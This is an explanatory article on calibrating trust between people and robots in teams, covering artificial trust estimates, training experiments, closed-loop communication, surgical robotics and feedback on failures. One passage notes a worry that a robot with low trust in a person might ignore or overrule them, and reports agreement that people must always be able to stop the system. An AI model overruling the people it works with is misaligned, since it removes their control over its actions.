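Suppose a search robot needs someone to check an unclear image within a minute. Ana identifies casualties correctly 95% of the time, but she is busy and has only a 30% chance of answering in time. Ben is right 80% of the time and has a 90% chance of answering in time. The robot has about a 29% chance of getting a correct answer in time from Ana (0.95 × 0.3) and a 72% chance from Ben (0.8 × 0.9), so it should ask Ben.

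The estimate is useful for this decision but would be unfair as a judgement of Ana. If the robot shared "Ana, 29%" with the rest of the team, people might think she was bad at spotting casualties. The robot therefore has to record ability and availability separately, and it has to ask Ana sometimes, or it will get no new evidence about her.

Some researchers object to the idea of artificial trust because they think only humans can trust, and they would have designers speak of expected reliability instead. Tielman and colleagues answer that the term refers to a mechanism inspired by human trust, not necessarily identical to it. A practical objection is harder to answer. People worry about machines classing them as untrustworthy, and a robot that has little trust in someone might ignore or overrule them when it shouldn't. Tielman and colleagues suggest that it may be better for robots to trust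 people too much than too little, especially when a decision is morally sensitive. They also report common agreement that a person must always be able to stop the system.

A robot's estimate of a person's trustworthiness is hard to check because there is no simple measure to compare it with. A robot may see that someone has not finished a task without seeing that they stopped to help a colleague. Researchers could instead test whether teams perform better when the robot uses its estimates, but a team might do well for other reasons even if the estimates were poor.

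People would also need to know that the robot was making such estimates. Tielman and colleagues note that hearing "I don't trust you" could damage the working relationship. In Ana's case, the robot could say, "I'm asking Ben because he's closer." That gives her the actual reason and lets her correct the robot if she has just come downstairs.

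## Can people be trained to work with robots at the right level of trust?

Most research on human-machine teams has focused on the machines, according to Dubrow and Orvis's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2019). But people can also learn what to tell a robot, what to ask it and what to expect of it. Training might improve how a team communicates or performs without making anyone's trust more accurate, so it matters which of these an experiment measured.

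### Learning to expect failures or to share information

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of training using the simulated aircraft described earlier. Sixty recruits formed 30 teams, each with a navigator and a photographer, while a hidden experimenter played the software pilot. These appear to be the teams whose messages Bhatti and colleagues analysed together. Ten teams received each kind of training, and another ten received only basic training. Everyone studied slides for 30 minutes and then flew a 40-minute practice mission.

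| Training | Slides | Practice mission |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Controls, roles and the usual order of messages | The pilot waited 60 seconds before sending or requesting overdue information |
| Coordination | Also explained who has which information, and encouraged people to share it | The pilot waited only 20 seconds |
| Calibration | Also warned that the pilot was "still in development", made mistakes and needed persistence | The pilot answered late, and a researcher told people to resend the message because it might be malfunctioning |

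The teams then flew five missions. The first had no failures, and each of the others had two, in the equipment, the pilot or both. The results supported neither of the researchers' predictions. They had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, in which people had to pass on information missing from a teammate's screen, and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures, because people who were ready for misunderstandings would notice them and keep trying.

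| Outcome | Coordination compared with basic training | Calibration compared with basic training |
|---|---|---|
| Information sent per request for information | Higher (p = 0.030) | No clear difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Higher (p = 0.007) | No clear difference |
| Pilot's failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No clear difference |
| Equipment failures overcome | No clear difference | No clear difference |
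| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Trust on an eight-question scale | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The pilot sent information early only in the practice mission, but people who had flown with it kept sharing information more readily afterwards. Johnson and colleagues think this habit helped them communicate with a pilot that misunderstood messages. Equipment failures required something they hadn't practised, such as sending a message through a different teammate.

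These results need to be replicated. Each group faced only 30 of the pilot's failures, three per team. The efficiency test also seems to count every target as independent evidence, even though the training differed only between teams, so it probably overstates the certainty of that result.

It is even less clear that calibration training calibrated anyone's trust. Teams that received it trusted the pilot about as much after the last mission as after the first, and by then they trusted it more than the other teams did. But the pilot had the same scripted failures in every group, so it deserved the same trust from all of them. Ratings of agreement with "I trusted the pilot" also can't be compared with the pilot's success rate. The last questionnaire followed the cyber-attack, so a fall in trust would have been reasonable. The warning may have given people realistic expectations or a reason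 to excuse the pilot.

More accurate trust also had little chance to improve performance here. Only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so people could persist with it or give up, but they couldn't take over.

### Team building before the work starts

Other researchers have tried to improve the relationship before the work begins. In *The Trust Project*, conducted for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Rivers, Lohani and colleagues (2016) had 66 people meet a robot avatar in a virtual world. The robot held a social and emotional conversation meant to build a team with some people, and a strictly informational conversation of similar length with the others. Each person and the robot then ranked items for survival on the Moon and examined simulated intelligence reports to identify a suspected bomber. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved their rankings towards the robot's.

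Among people who had the social conversation, those who trusted the robot more also relied on it more. The standardised slope between trust and reliance was 0.60 for this group and 0.004 for the other, but the difference between the slopes narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06) and the analysis covered only 40 people. People who had the social conversation also felt better able to cope with stress, averaging 4.20 compared with 3.76 in the other group.

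Rivers and colleagues report a closer link between trust and reliance, but they don't report that the social conversation raised the average level of either, and they give no results for performance. The experiment also can't show whether people relied on the robot wisely, because the robot's advice had no merit of its own. The robot produced its ranking by rearranging each participant's own, for example by moving their first choice to fourth place. This gave everyone the same distance to move, which avoids one problem with influence scores.

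Walliser's (2017) dissertation, *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*, describes two experiments. In the first, people who considered their human or autonomous partner a teammate showed better feelings and behaviour than people who considered it a tool, but they didn't perform significantly better. In the second, setting goals and clarifying roles with their partner before starting improved people's feelings, behaviour and performance.

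The difference makes sense because goals and roles contain information. A firefighter who has agreed that the rover will search the ground floor knows where to go next, whether or not they feel closer to the rover. But better performance doesn't show that people trusted their partner the right amount. Someone could follow a clear plan with a robot and still overestimate how well the robot does its part.

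### Swapping jobs with the robot

Cross-training, in which teammates learn each other's jobs, is common in human teams. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted it for a task in which a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want the robot to drill each one immediately. The pair trains in a virtual environment:

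1. The robot starts with a plan for its own job and an estimate of what the person will do in each situation.
2. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills. The robot watches what the person does and updates its estimate.
3. In the rotation phase, they swap. The person drills, and the robot places screws the way it expects the person to.
4. The robot raises the value it assigns to each drilling action the person chose, then works out a new plan.
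5. They repeat both phases until the training ends.

The robot's estimate is a running count. Suppose it starts with a 50% expectation that the person will place a second screw before wanting the first one drilled, and its designers give that expectation the weight of ten observations. If the person does this five times out of five, the estimate rises to (5 + 5) ÷ (10 + 5), or 67%. The researchers measured the robot's remaining uncertainty as entropy. For a choice between two actions, one of which has probability p, this is:

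entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

In the example, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.92, and it would fall to 0.47 if the estimate rose to 90%. The full measure averages the entropy over all the situations in the task, giving more weight to those that occur more often.

To test the method, Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people and gave the robot a starting plan that clearly differed from what each person wanted. Half the teams cross-trained. In the others, the person rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. According to MIT News, all the teams then did the real task in their normal roles. In the cross-trained teams, the person and robot spent 71% more time working simultaneously, and the person spent 41% less time idle. Cross-trained participants also agreed more strongly that the robot was trustworthy and had acted as they preferred.

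Some of the extra trust was probably deserved, because the robot had learned more about how its partner liked to work. Cross-training can raise trust and trustworthiness together, which is better than raising trust alone. But the experiment didn't measure whether they rose by the same amount. It also compared cross-training only with training in which participants rated the robot's actions. Participants had already described their preferred method in words, and a robot that could follow that description might have needed much less training of either kind.

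Cross-training also takes time. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2017 account of this research, notes that complex tasks require many rounds, which people can find tedious.

A simpler approach is to train only the people and leave the robot unchanged. In the European project BugWright2, the engineers who built the inspection robots could explain each robot's abilities as a role in a scenario. Teams also held briefings and debriefings. *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* (2023) credits these with greater cohesion and better-calibrated trust. This is encouraging, but a project's account of its own experience is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that had no briefings.

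### Repeating instructions back

Closed-loop communication is one of the easiest habits to teach. The sender addresses someone by name, the recipient repeats the message, and the sender corrects or confirms it. The recipient later reports that the job is done. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* compares this with a messaging app, which marks messages as sent, received and seen, though only a reply shows that the other person has understood.

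Suppose a firefighter wants a rover to search room 14.

| Step | Example | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Name the robot and the job | "Rover Two, search room 14." | The wrong robot responds |
| The robot repeats the order | It says that it will search room 40 | It misheard, or, if it stays silent, it heard nothing |
| The person corrects or confirms | "No, room one-four." | The robot sets off on a misheard order |
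| The robot reports the result | It has searched room 14 but couldn't see behind the bed | The person assumes that the search was complete |

If the robot misunderstands ten of every hundred orders and its replies reveal nine of those errors, an attentive person can stop those nine, so that only one wrong order goes ahead. The person also learns how often the robot mishears them, which should make their trust in its hearing more accurate. Because the robot repeats every order, people can check its hearing without seeming rude.

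The method won't catch every error. If the person says "room 14" but means room 15, the robot will repeat the mistake. It might also repeat the right words and then go to the wrong place, because recognising speech and planning a route are different abilities. It is safer for the robot to describe what it will do, such as taking the second door on the left. Even that wouldn't catch false messages like the pilot's in the cyber-attack, so people also need an independent way to check.

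#### Evidence from robot-assisted surgery

Closed-loop communication is associated with faster, more efficient work in resuscitation, but that evidence comes from human teams. Robot-assisted surgery is slightly closer to working with a robot teammate, although the surgical robot is an instrument that the surgeon controls from a console, typically two to five metres from the patient. With their head inside the console, surgeons can't directly see their colleagues' movements and gestures, so the team depends more on explicit speech.

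*Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* lists nine kinds of communication problem, including misunderstood and unacknowledged messages. The most common was having to repeat information, because the assistant and the scrub nurse couldn't hear the surgeon clearly or didn't know whom the surgeon was addressing. Using names and acknowledging messages should help with both.

Nyein, Canady and colleagues (2025), in *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery*, reviewed 54 studies and found that training could improve ratings of teamwork and other non-technical skills. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* reports a study in which Schiff and colleagues estimated that, for each standard deviation by which people rated communication as worse, patients lost about 51 ml more blood and operations took 31 minutes longer. This doesn't show that poor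 communication caused the harm, since a difficult operation could cause bleeding, delays and strained conversation.

The same review describes a study in which surgeons and their two bedside assistants communicated mostly without words, helped by screens that showed everyone the surgeon's view. Saying everything aloud may waste time when both partners can see the result. It is most useful for a robot teammate to repeat orders when the person can't see what it is doing.

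None of this research shows whether surgical staff trusted the robot the right amount. It supports teaching people to communicate clearly around a robot, but only indirectly supports using the same routine with one.

### What employers can control

Employers decide how workers first hear about a robot, how much they practise with it and what they learn about its results. In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) argue that people often trust a new machine too much at first because they assume it works perfectly, and that visible errors can then push their trust too low. The review recommends teaching workers about the machine's purpose, methods and abilities, but reports no trials of such teaching.

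#### Introductions

The way a robot is introduced can change how much people trust it. Lucas and colleagues' review describes research in which people trusted an AI "teammate" more than an AI "assistant", unless they were told that the assistant should have a say in the task. An employer who calls a robot a teammate may therefore get workers to trust it more, but they will know no more about what it can do.

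Workers also worry about losing their jobs and about who will see their data. If an employer has no plans to replace anyone and respects workers' privacy, telling them so can correct undertrust. If the employer intends to sell the data, lower trust is correct, and a reassuring introduction would make workers' trust less accurate.

Webb and Hunt suggest that, before a routine mission, people answer a short survey about their trust, learn how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail, and agree as a team when a person will take control. This could correct false ideas, such as believing that a search robot has the loyalty of a trained dog. They don't know whether such training works best hours, days or weeks beforehand.

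#### Practice with failures

Practice lets people see a robot fail when little is at stake. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites research in which the first failure reduced trust most sharply, so it is better for that failure to happen in training. The paper also describes professional dancers who came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its movements. Their increased trust seems justified, but in another study trust rose over several sessions while the robot's error rate stayed the same, and people may just have got used to the robot.

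Trainers also have to make clear what counts as a failure. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot moving objects and had them bet on the robot or a coin toss. Picking the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place lowered the robot's perceived reliability less than dropping an object or freezing did. Participants mistook some of the failures for successes. A new worker might likewise see a robot smoothly put a part in the wrong bin and think it had done the task correctly.

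Ordinary practice may not include the conditions that matter most. If one room in 20 has smoke, a trainee who watches a robot search ten rooms has about a 60% chance of seeing none with smoke. A trainer can add more smoky rooms, but should tell the trainee how rare they are at work. The search robot from the earlier example is right 90% of the time in clear air and 60% in smoke. If half the practice rooms have smoke, it will be right about 75% of the time in training but 88.5% at work. A trainee who remembers only its overall training score will undertrust it at work by 13.5 percentage points.

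#### Feedback

After training, people need to know how the robot's work turned out, including failures they didn't notice. Employers can collect results that no single worker sees and report them by task and condition, such as casualties the robot missed in smoke.

Nyein and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons learning to operate robots worked faster and made fewer errors after feedback on their results than after feedback on their method or no feedback. The study shows that feedback on results can improve people's skill, but not that it calibrates their trust. People also have to judge their own skill when choosing between themselves and a robot.

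### Does knowing about failures make trust more selective?

In another example, the same search robot works with smoke in half the rooms. Its teammate is right 75% of the time when working alone, and starts out expecting the robot to be right 90% of the time in every room.

| What the person learns | Trust in clear air | Trust in smoke | Average calibration error | Rooms judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
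| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 15 points | 75% |
| "It makes mistakes" | 70% | 70% | 15 points | 75% |
| "It makes mistakes in smoke" | 90% | 60% | 0 points | 82.5% |

After the general warning, a person who used to rely on the robot everywhere stops relying on it at all, which is also a mistake because the robot works well in clear air. The specific warning lets them keep relying on it there and stop only in smoke, where it works poorly.

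People don't always separate how selectively they trust from how much they trust overall. In the four-drone experiment, accuracy information made trust more selective but also lowered it for the three perfect drones. Calibration training in Johnson and colleagues' experiment doesn't appear to have made trust more selective or lowered it. The training warned people that the pilot made mistakes but didn't tell them which messages it would misunderstand, and their overall trust held steady.

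Okamura and Yamada's text warnings came closer to the ideal, but they arrived during the task, so people didn't have to remember a lesson or recognise for themselves when it applied. Training given in advance has to teach both the weakness and its signs, such as smoke in the doorway or a label too small for the camera. If a robot's failures have no visible pattern, people can learn only its overall success rate and use that to decide whether to rely on the robot at all.
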